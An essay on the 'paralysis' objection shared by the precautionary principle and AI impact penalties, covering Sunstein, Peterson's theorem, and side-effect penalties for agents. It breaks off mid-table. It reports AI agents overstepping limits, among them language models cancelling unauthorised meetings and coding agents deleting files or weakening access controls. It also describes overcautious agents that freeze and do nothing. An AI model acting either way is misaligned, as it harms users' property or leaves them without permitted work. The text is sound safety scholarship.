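# The Paralysis Objection to the Precautionary Principle and to AI Impact Penalties

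## What the precautionary principle and an impact penalty say

Under the precautionary principle in environmental and health law, governments guard against a threat before scientists have proved that it is real. In artificial intelligence research, an impact penalty lowers a software agent's score in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings, so that it does its job without causing damage along the way. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the principle for decades, and computer scientists have worked on the penalty for about ten years, largely separately from them. Critics of each make much the same objection, usually called paralysis, which is that a rule meant to guard against harm ends up blocking everything, and the people who apply it overlook how much harm comes from doing nothing.

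### Weak and strong precaution

Part of the case for precaution comes from past cases in which regulators waited too long for proof of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof that it causes lung disease came too late for many of the people exposed. A Swedish act of 1969 allowed authorities to restrict an activity because of a mere risk, if the risk was not too remote, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. The principle has since entered the European Union's treaties and the law of several countries, but it has no generally accepted definition, and one scholar counted at least 19 different ones.

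Two wordings of the precautionary principle are often cited. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective protective measures. The second comes from a less official group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators, whom the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

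The two sentences look alike but differ substantially. The Rio sentence applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. The Wingspread sentence creates a duty to act on any threat of harm, with no cost test. The Wingspread text also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Wingspread group asked decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action", but did not say how to count the harm that no action might cause.

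Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges such wordings on a continuum from weak to strong. The weak principle is roughly the Rio sentence, that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. Sunstein's strong principle requires regulation of any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost high. The risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, but once it does, there is a presumption in favour of strict controls. This goes further than the Wingspread group did, at least on paper. Other writers use the label differently. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, uses "strong" to mean a shift in the burden of proof and denies that the strong principle requires eliminating all risk. "Strong" here has Sunstein's meaning, because that is the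 version he accuses of paralysis.

Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he regards as a truism. It may be more than that, because not everyone accepts it. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until they could be sure it was a problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many cases in which opponents of regulation argued from the absence of proof. But the weak version only rules out lack of proof as a bad reason for waiting. It does not forbid any course of action, so it cannot paralyse anyone.

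### Risk and uncertainty

Both wordings are about decisions under incomplete knowledge. Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech treats as the same. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. For example, a one per cent chance of losing $1,980 has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,980, or $19.80, which can be compared with the price of avoiding it. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain, which is also why they buy insurance. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities, so there is no expected loss to calculate. Ignorance is worse still, because some of the possible outcomes are also unknown.

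Precaution is mostly meant for uncertainty, where even cautious people disagree about whether to act. The encyclopedia includes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, the lake might recover by itself, or it might die whatever anyone does. The chemical will certainly do some harm to the animals that drink there. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, adding the chemical gives −5, −5 or −17 in the three cases, and doing nothing gives −12, 0 or −12.

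Someone who picks the option with the best worst case does nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Someone who minimizes the largest possible regret adds the chemical, because doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than adding it, while adding it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing. Hansson thinks the best-worst-case rule is the truly precautionary one, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend the regret rule. So the cautious choice is not always to leave things alone, and the meaning of "precaution" alone does not determine which choice is cautious.

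### What a reward leaves out

In AI research, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward function doesn't count towards that total.

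Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the consequence in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designer rewards it for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot loses no reward by knocking over the vase and saves a moment, so the highest-scoring behaviour includes breaking it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage the electrical sockets, the walls or anything else in the building, and no designer will think of it all. Researchers call such damage a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes and the task did not call for.

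The reward effectively has two parts. One describes the task, which the designer has thought hard about. The other describes how to treat the rest of the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this second part is much easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything outside the task. As a crude substitute, they suggest that a designer who cannot list the bad changes can discourage change in general. Their reason is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. The approach depends heavily on this assumption, which makes the present state of things the standard of safety. Sunstein criticizes supporters of precaution for a similar habit of assuming that nature is benign.

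Current AI systems, which take instructions in English rather than as a reward function, still sometimes complete a task but change things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change the models made with a list of what the user had authorised. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs they also did something unauthorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. The test measures breaches of permission, not damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for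 the more serious cases, in which the agent finishes a harmless job but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls on the way.

### The penalty, part by part

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote down an early version of the remedy: take the agent's ordinary goal and subtract a term for its impact on the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, then split the impact term into two separate design choices, which gives the general form:

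reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

Suppose the cleaning robot has to mop up a spill on the far side of a room, with the vase on the direct path. The numbers here are invented. The task reward is 10 points for a mopped floor, minus 1 point for each second of travel. The direct path takes four seconds and earns 6 points, the path around the vase takes six seconds and earns 4 points, and standing still earns 0.

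The baseline is the state of the world against which the designer measures the robot's impact. In this example, it is the room as it would be if the robot did nothing, with the vase whole and the spill still on the floor. The designer defines "doing nothing" by naming one of the robot's actions the null action, which for Krakovna and colleagues has the same effect as switching the robot off for that step. The designer could instead use another baseline, such as the room as the robot first found it, and the choice greatly affects the robot's behaviour.

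The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual room and the baseline room into a number. A broken vase might count 5 and a vanished spill 1. The vanished spill counts even though the owner wanted a clean floor, because a simple measure of this kind registers the size of a change, not whether anyone welcomes it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses a baseline to judge good and bad. Its baseline is the value that people would get with no agent deployed, and an agent counts as detrimental if it leaves them with less. That calculation requires knowing what people value, which the designer of an impact penalty has not managed to write down.

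The penalty weight, λ, sets how much all this counts against the task.

| Robot's choice | Task reward | Deviation | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | −24 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase. For any λ between 0.4 and 4, it goes around the vase, as its owner would like. Above 4, it stands still, because the penalty for even the most careful way of mopping the floor is larger than the reward for mopping it.

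An impact penalty discourages side effects without prohibiting them, so an agent will still cause one if the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot break an egg, even if its owner wants an omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but avoids breaking the vase because the reward for a short cut is small.

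### Three objections under one name

"Paralysis" covers three complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The contradiction form of the objection is that a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein raises it against the strong precautionary principle, arguing that every option open to a regulator creates some risk. For example, if a regulator approves a new medicine quickly, some patients may die of a side effect that longer trials would have revealed, but if the regulator waits, others may die without it. A rule against every decision that might lead to deaths would therefore forbid both approving the medicine quickly and waiting.

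Freezing, by contrast, happens when the rule permits doing nothing and so always selects it, as with the robot at λ = 5. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, observed this with attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In most of their small simulated worlds, reaching the goal square earned 1 point and ended the episode. Because the agent can pursue no other goals after the episode ends, the scaled penalty for finishing is also 1, and the net reward is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. A lower λ fixes this case, but Lindner and colleagues doubt that a good value always exists. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, every action appears to have a large impact, and the designer may have to choose between an agent that does nothing and one that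 the penalty hardly restrains.

A penalty can also make an agent less active without paralysing it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment that penalised language-model agents for doing one another favours that harmed an absent team. In situations designed as traps, the rate of harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the rate at which agents granted favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents were far from paralysed, and the penalty was on a specified harm rather than on change in general, but some of the reduction in harm came from granting fewer favours.

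Another problem is that the rule counts harm done by acting but not harm allowed by not acting. A drug regulator who counts only the victims of approved medicines makes this mistake. Lindner and colleagues give an equivalent example for machines, in which an agent is driving a car on a motorway and doing nothing would probably lead to a crash. If the baseline is the car with nobody steering, the crash is part of the baseline, so letting it happen has no measured impact, while steering safely home has a large one. Freezing does not always allow such harm, since a robot that leaves a spill on the floor may just be useless.

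If we count the deaths that could result from either releasing the medicine or withholding it, the strong principle forbids both. We can avoid this contradiction by counting only the deaths from releasing it, but then we ignore the harm to patients who are waiting for it.

For AI agents, the designer has usually settled this question in advance through the way the penalty is calculated. When the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent that does nothing has zero deviation from it. In attainable utility preservation, the penalty for an action *a* in state *s* is the sum, over all the other goals *i*, of |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|, where Q is the score the agent could still reach on that goal and ∅ is the null action. When *a* is ∅, every term is zero. Turner and colleagues list this among the advantages of their baseline.

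One exception is a penalty that uses the agent's starting state as its baseline. The world changes whatever the agent does, so the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant environment in which such an agent has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Even so, a penalty of this kind cannot produce a contradiction. It gives each option a score, and among a finite number of scores there is always a highest, however low they all are, whereas a rule made of prohibitions may forbid every option.

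Read literally, the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, while most impact penalties assign no penalty to inaction. In practice the difference may be smaller. A regulator who applies the principle only to new products, and never considers how existing products or the lack of new ones affect people, has in effect taken the status quo as a baseline and set the penalty for staying there at zero. This removes the contradiction, but the regulator is then open to the same two objections as the robot's designer, that the rule leads to paralysis and that it leaves some harm uncounted.

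## Sunstein's and Peterson's arguments that precaution gives no guidance

Sunstein and the philosopher Martin Peterson both conclude that the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Sunstein bases his argument on regulatory cases in which every decision carries some risk. Peterson uses decision theory to argue that a precautionary rule conflicts with other conditions that sensible choices should meet. These conditions are precise enough to test on an AI agent, because the agent's designer has to specify exactly how it ranks its options.

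### A risk in every option

A regulator can ban a product, control it loosely or leave it alone. Sunstein argues that in the cases people dispute, each of these choices carries its own plausible risk, so the strong principle forbids all of them.

Sunstein distinguishes this objection from the more familiar complaint that a country which pays to remove every improbable hazard will impoverish itself. He finds that complaint convincing up to a point, but heavy spending also harms health, and a consistent precautionary rule would have to guard against that too.

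Arsenic in drinking water was among the most controversial environmental issues of the Bush administration's first year. The American standard allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to cut it to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives a year. Precaution seems to require the stricter limit if it means guarding against the worst case. But Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced water companies in parts of the West and Midwest to close, and their customers had then dug private wells with worse water. A stricter limit might therefore expose some people to more arsenic.

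New drugs can do serious harm, which is a reason for regulators to demand more tests. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a first-stage trial in London in March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. But more tests also make patients wait longer for good drugs, a delay economists call the drug lag. Sunstein therefore asks whether demanding more tests or fewer is the precautionary policy.

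Sunstein's example of genetically modified food works the same way. Some people fear serious ecological damage and risks to health. Others expect cheaper and healthier crops, such as "golden rice", to prevent many deaths in poor countries, in which case a ban would cause those deaths. Sunstein needs to show only that a ban might cause them, because a possible harm is enough to trigger the strong principle. He does not claim that the benefits are certain or that they outweigh the risks.

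The harm from strict regulation differs across these cases. A tighter arsenic limit may create a substitute risk, as a ban on asbestos does when some of the replacements cause cancer. Slow drug approval or a ban on genetically modified crops deprives people of a benefit. Limits on ground-level ozone reduce the damage it does to health, but there is evidence that ozone also reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so the principle seems to require both strict limits and no limits at all.

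A defender of the principle can deny that it applies to the regulator's own decisions, as Sunstein assumes. Many of the wordings he quotes apply to activities, such as selling a chemical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that a government's duty not to harm people overrides its weaker duty to do them good, which makes harm from a regulatory decision worse than a lost benefit. On that view, a regulator may be slow to approve medicines, but only by giving less weight to the patients who are waiting for them. The view helps the defender less with arsenic, because the strict limit itself drives people to dirtier wells.

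### Why the principle still seems useful

Many people think the strong principle guides them, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that they think so because they see only some of the risks, and he draws on behavioural economics to explain why they overlook the others.

People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain (loss aversion), so a side effect of a new drug weighs more with them than the recovery it might bring. They tend to think of nature as benign, so they see danger as coming mainly from human interference. They judge a hazard by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and so worry more about plane crashes than heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is (probability neglect). Sunstein puts most of the blame on what he calls system neglect, which is looking at one problem and missing the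 other effects of solving it. For example, someone who thinks only about arsenic in the public water supply will not think of private wells.

Sunstein finds the same selectiveness in governments. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. He concludes that no country is precautionary about everything. Self-interest also plays a part, as when European farmers appeal to precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

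This account explains how people could be mistaken about the principle, but it doesn't show that they are. Someone who worries about the risks on only one side of a decision may have overlooked the risks on the other side, or may have correctly judged them to be smaller. The only way to find out is to compare the risks case by case.

### Whether the risks balance

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein relies on two unstated assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel also disputes that these risks are usually about equal.

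Sunstein states the first assumption himself. He defines the strong principle so that almost any plausible risk triggers it, and says that many of its most enthusiastic supporters understand it that way. Some of the wordings he quotes support this reading. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, for example, suggests that activities should not proceed when their possible bad effects are "not fully understood". But one of his strongest examples, the 2002 testimony of the president of Friends of the Earth to a Senate subcommittee, covers only a risk of "significant" damage. If only serious harm triggers the principle, many of the contradictions disappear, because often only one of the options threatens serious harm. The contradiction remains in the drug example, since people may die whichever way the regulator decides.

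Sunstein's contradiction does not depend on the risks being evenly balanced. A rule that forbids every option with a serious risk forbids two such options even if one is ten times as dangerous as the other. But few regulators would follow such a rule, and once they may compare the risks, a large difference is enough to guide their choice. Randall accepts that such comparisons matter, and that a precaution should not leave people facing a greater threat overall.

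The best-known evidence on how the risks compare comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, collected cases in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. The encyclopedia cites these studies as evidence that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are typically unequal. But the editors were looking for late reactions, so their collection cannot show how often an early reaction would have been a mistake.

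The second volume, in 2013, took up that question. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which a government had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. They found that only four were false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled whether it was real, no government had regulated it, or the case was a trade-off between risks.

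Four out of 88 is a low count and good evidence against the idea that precaution is mostly baseless fear, but it bears less on Sunstein's argument. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the danger was real, while Sunstein asks what downsides the precaution had. They also did not count trade-offs between risks, his main subject, as false alarms. A medicine that reached patients five years late would probably not appear on a list like theirs. A needless precaution can also kill people, as the swine flu response did.

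The cases of late action also count against Sunstein's view that the weak principle is a truism, since governments did wait for proof. Steel adds that the weak principle restricts how a government may reach its decisions. Cost–benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so officials who insist on it where none exist will do nothing because of uncertainty, which the weak principle forbids. The principle still does not determine what they should do instead. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure of the risk when the evidence is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still.

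So a critic who wants to reject precaution entirely has to show that every version with real content defeats itself. Sunstein showed this for one very demanding version, and Peterson tried to show it for any version that tells people which action to choose.

### Peterson's theorem

Peterson published his theorem in 2006 in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. The theorem applies when a decision-maker can say that one outcome is more likely than another but cannot give numerical probabilities. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones, where "fatal" means bad enough to call for precaution.

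Because the principle has no agreed definition, Peterson looked for a claim modest enough for every supporter to accept. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) describes it as the claim that people should prefer the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome. It applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough to matter.

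The table gives this condition and Peterson's three others in simplified symbols. X ≻ Y means that the decision-maker prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that the two are equally good, and X ≿ Y means that X is at least as good as Y. L(X) is the likelihood that X ends in the fatal outcome, L* is the lowest likelihood that is not negligible, and ≫ means "sufficiently more likely".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
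|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to be fatal | If L(Y) ≫ L(X) ≥ L*, then X ≻ Y |
| Archimedes | Better chances among the non-fatal outcomes can exactly make up for some rise in the chance of the fatal one | For every X with a fatal outcome there is an X′ with L(X′) > L(X) and X′ ∼ X |
| Dominance | An option that turns out at least as well in every state of the world is not the worse one | If X(s) is at least as good as Y(s) for every state s, then not Y ≻ X |
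| Total order | The decision-maker can rank all the options, with ties but without going round in a circle | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X; if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |

Peterson proves that no ranking of options meets all four conditions. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives a later proof that is easier to follow. It drops dominance and requires only transitivity, the part of the total order condition that rules out circular rankings. It also weakens Archimedes, so that the benefits must at least make up for the extra risk but need not match it exactly.

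Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal explosion, and that a difference of 5 percentage points is enough to call for precaution. The owner proposes an expansion that raises the chance to 2 per cent but brings the town enough benefits to make the expanded plant at least as good as the original. Archimedes guarantees that some set of benefits is enough. The owner then proposes more expansions on the same terms, each adding 1 percentage point, until the chance reaches 6 per cent. Each version is at least as good as the one before it, so by transitivity the plant at 6 per cent is at least as good as the plant at 1 per cent. But the difference is now 5 points, so precaution requires the town to prefer the original, which contradicts that ranking.

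The proof also assumes that small increases in likelihood eventually add up to a sufficient one. Stefánsson acknowledges this assumption and notes that Peterson's argument depends on it too.

The problem is the proviso that small differences can be ignored. Supporters of precaution want something like it, because otherwise they would have to reject any benefit, however large, that came with the slightest increase in catastrophic risk. Stefánsson therefore tries another proviso, under which catastrophic risk can be ignored below a fixed threshold. This version is consistent with transitivity, but a regulator who follows it can approve a series of chemicals one at a time and then find the whole set unacceptable. If each of ten chemicals has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the ten together have a chance of nearly 10 per cent. To avoid this, the regulator would have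 to assess all products and policies together, which Stefánsson considers impossible in practice.

Peterson also proved a theorem about a cruder rule, under which options are equally good if they have the same total chance of a fatal outcome. For example, suppose two factories each have a 2 per cent chance of a fatal accident. An accident at the first would probably kill ten people but might kill a thousand, while an accident at the second would probably kill a thousand but might kill ten. The rule treats the factories as equally good, although the first is clearly better. It therefore violates the condition that, other things being equal, an option is better if its bad outcome is less likely.

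### The replies to Peterson

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the theorem but disputes its conditions, above all Archimedes. People who believe in precaution single out fatal outcomes because they think ordinary benefits cannot make up for them. Archimedes implies that ordinary benefits can, so its conflict with precaution is unsurprising. Peterson also introduced the condition specifically for this theorem, and unlike dominance and total order, it is not part of standard decision theory.

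Boyer-Kassem also objects that the precaution condition looks only at the single most likely way for each option to go wrong. In his example a nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can try method X or method Y. Suppose that Y would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10 per cent chance, and that X would kill them in five other situations with a 4 per cent chance each. Peterson's condition compares 10 with 4 and recommends X, even though X is twice as likely to kill the team. (The percentages are invented, but the structure is Boyer-Kassem's.)

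Stefánsson answers that decision theorists would normally merge the five situations into one, since they all end the same way. He concedes that several different fatal outcomes might still be a problem for the condition, so he applies it only where each option has a single fatal outcome. That is enough, because a general principle is false if it gives the wrong answer in even one kind of case.

A further objection is that Peterson's conditions compare outcomes, so they apply only when someone can list the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem points out that precaution may matter most when nobody can. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, no list of outcomes would have included that one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply from Randall, who says that Peterson assumes a full list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least rough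 comparisons of likelihood. These are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, so Randall thinks it unsurprising that a principle meant for worse conditions does badly under them.

Later work has weakened this reply. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves versions of both theorems that do not require the decision-maker to be able to compare every pair of outcomes by likelihood or value. The list of outcomes can be vague and open to revision. Stewart also drops dominance and the ranking, and assumes only that the decision-maker finds at least one option acceptable in any set. Randall's and Boyer-Kassem's objection then applies only when nobody has even a provisional idea of what might go wrong, and Stewart doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting use in that case.

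His version also makes the theorem look less surprising. Precaution now requires that an option is never acceptable if it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative. Archimedes now requires only that the riskier option is acceptable in at least one pair. These two conditions contradict each other almost immediately, which supports Boyer-Kassem's view of where the conflict lies.

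Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, says he can answer every objection. But he admits that the intuition behind the Archimedes condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle", in a passage that Boyer-Kassem quotes in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Boyer-Kassem concludes that someone who believes in precaution is inconsistent only with a condition she never accepted. He thinks the theorem is useful because it shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis.

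The drawback of that defence is that someone who rejects even the weak form of Archimedes can never accept a greater risk of catastrophe for ordinary benefits. Stefánsson thinks this position is too implausible to deserve serious discussion, and notes that most defenders of precaution do accept some trade-offs. One of his examples is research on artificial intelligence, which most people support for benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses, even if they know that scholars have warned of catastrophe. Steel objects that without numbers nobody can say which benefit would "precisely" offset a given risk. Stefánsson's weaker condition avoids this problem, since people can be sure that a benefit is large enough without knowing exactly how large it had to be.

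Peterson's theorem therefore forces supporters of precaution to make a choice, although it does not prove that precaution is irrational. Supporters can refuse every trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, or accept some and give up the rule that the sufficiently safer option always wins. Stewart describes two ways to combine precaution with trade-offs by applying one after the other. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches would avoid catastrophe first, then maximize expected benefit among the remaining options. Stewart explores the reverse order, which keeps only the options that are best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then picks the most cautious of them. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe, not what to do.

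### Eggs, vases and Peterson's conditions

The designer of an agent faces the same choice and usually makes it in a line of code. An agent with an impact penalty ranks its options by their expected scores. Any two scores can be compared and the ranking can't contain cycles, so the agent meets the total order condition. If we judge outcomes by the same score, the agent also meets dominance, because an option that scores at least as high as another in every state has at least as high an expected score.

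The Archimedes condition also holds, as long as more reward is available. If a broken vase counts 5 and λ is 2, an action that raises the mopping robot's chance of breaking the vase by 10 percentage points adds 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 point to the expected penalty, which one extra point of task reward exactly offsets. Peterson's theorem then implies that the agent must violate the precaution condition. It does so because, for a high enough reward, it will choose an action that is far more likely to break the vase.

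This trade-off lets the agent break eggs for the omelette in Krakovna and colleagues' example. But the same arithmetic also applies to outcomes that nobody would want the agent to trade. If the designer assigns a finite number to a human death, some finite reward will outweigh it.

Making λ very large can restore precaution if the task reward has a ceiling. The mopping robot can never receive more than 10 points, so if λ × 0.1 × 5 is greater than 10, it will refuse any 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of breaking the vase. The Archimedes condition then fails, because a robot that already receives the maximum reward can't be compensated with more. But this requires a λ above 20, and the robot stands still at any λ above 4, so it would be precautious about the vase only because it never mopped the floor.

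A hard constraint gives up the Archimedes condition. It removes certain options however much reward they offer, and the agent then maximizes its reward among the rest. Bartha and DesRoches propose the same order for people. The precaution condition therefore holds for whatever the constraint covers. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. It is too rigid as a general protection against side effects, because a ban on irreversible change would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward.

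Such a ban also ignores the amount of damage, like the rule that treated the two factories alike. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a test of whether the agent can return to its starting state gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred. If the cook has to violate the ban at all, the ban gives it no reason to stop at three eggs.

The designer could loosen the constraint by allowing any action with, for example, less than a 1 per cent chance of irreversible damage. The problem in Stefánsson's example of the chemicals would then arise for the agent. If it checked its actions one at a time, it would accept a hundred actions that each had a chance just under 1 per cent, even though their combined chance of irreversible damage would be about 63 per cent if the risks were independent. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit to the agent's whole plan and everything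 else it may do later, taken together.

The wording of a constraint can determine which form of paralysis the agent faces. Suppose the eggs will go bad tomorrow if nobody uses them. If the rule is that the starting state must remain reachable, the agent breaks it whether it cooks the eggs or leaves them alone, which is Sunstein's contradiction on a small scale. If the rule is that the agent itself must not make the starting state unreachable, it may do nothing but may not cook, so it does nothing and the eggs go bad anyway.

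## The low-impact AI that may do nothing

A ceiling on the mopping robot's reward made it cautious about the vase, but only at a penalty weight that also stopped it mopping. Armstrong and Levinstein build such a ceiling into their proposal, and they recognised that the resulting AI might do nothing. They had in mind a machine much more powerful than a cleaning robot. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a patient's cancer could succeed by destroying every cell in her body. The more an AI can do, the more such outcomes its designer would have to forbid, so Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition of low impact that would make even a carelessly worded goal safe.

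### A comparison with a world without the AI

Their formula has the usual form, U = u − λR, where *u* is the task reward and *R* is the impact. The designer sets an upper limit on *u* that the AI can easily get close to. For example, a spam filter's score might stop rising once it catches almost all the spam. *R* has no upper limit, so beyond a certain point a more drastic plan increases the penalty but adds almost no reward.

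The baseline for *R* is a world in which the AI never switched on. To define this comparison precisely, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal arrives and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how the world would go in each case, and *R* is the difference between the two estimates. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people can't see it running, because their reaction would make the two worlds differ before the AI had done anything.

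Even so, the two worlds will differ in the position of almost every particle. Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is to describe the world coarsely, with a list of millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every variable on the list has the same value in both. If V_w is the list of values in world *w*, one possible measure of impact is:

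R = max over *w* of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For each combination of values, the AI compares how probable that combination is with the AI on and with it off, and *R* is the largest gap. The AI only estimates the variables, so nobody has to measure them. No single variable matters much. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of a billion unrelated quantities.

Because *R* compares probabilities, the AI can ignore some of the accidents it causes. Suppose it makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed the result, but the AI couldn't have predicted this, so the probability of Alice winning was about the same with the AI as without it. Armstrong and Levinstein think such a breakfast should count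 as low impact.

This version of *R* does have an upper limit, because a difference between two probabilities is never more than 1. It can also miss enormous changes. If there are a million equally likely combinations without the AI and a million entirely different ones with it, the largest difference in probability is only one in a million. The formula would detect an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but not one that replaces one wide range of futures with another.

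Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as only one option. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had little impact, so they also suggest measuring an AI's impact by how much evidence from, say, 50 years in the future an ideal observer would need to work out that the AI had been turned on. The more evidence the observer needs, the lower the impact.

### When no penalty weight works

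The designer still has to choose λ. The obvious method is to start with a λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The designer might lower λ a million times without any effect, and the next step might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

They also fear that no safe range exists. If people can tell that the AI has acted, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. An AI that foresees these effects will assign a large impact to even a modest action.

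A made-up example shows how the safe range can disappear. An AI can do nothing, follow a careful plan or follow a reckless one. Doing nothing earns 0 and has an impact of 0. The careful plan earns 8 and has an impact of 10, while the reckless plan earns 10 and has an impact of 11. In both plans, 9 units of the impact come from changes that any action causes and nobody cares about, such as the movement of air molecules.

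| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, all impact counted | 8 | 10 | 3 | −2 | −42 | −82 |
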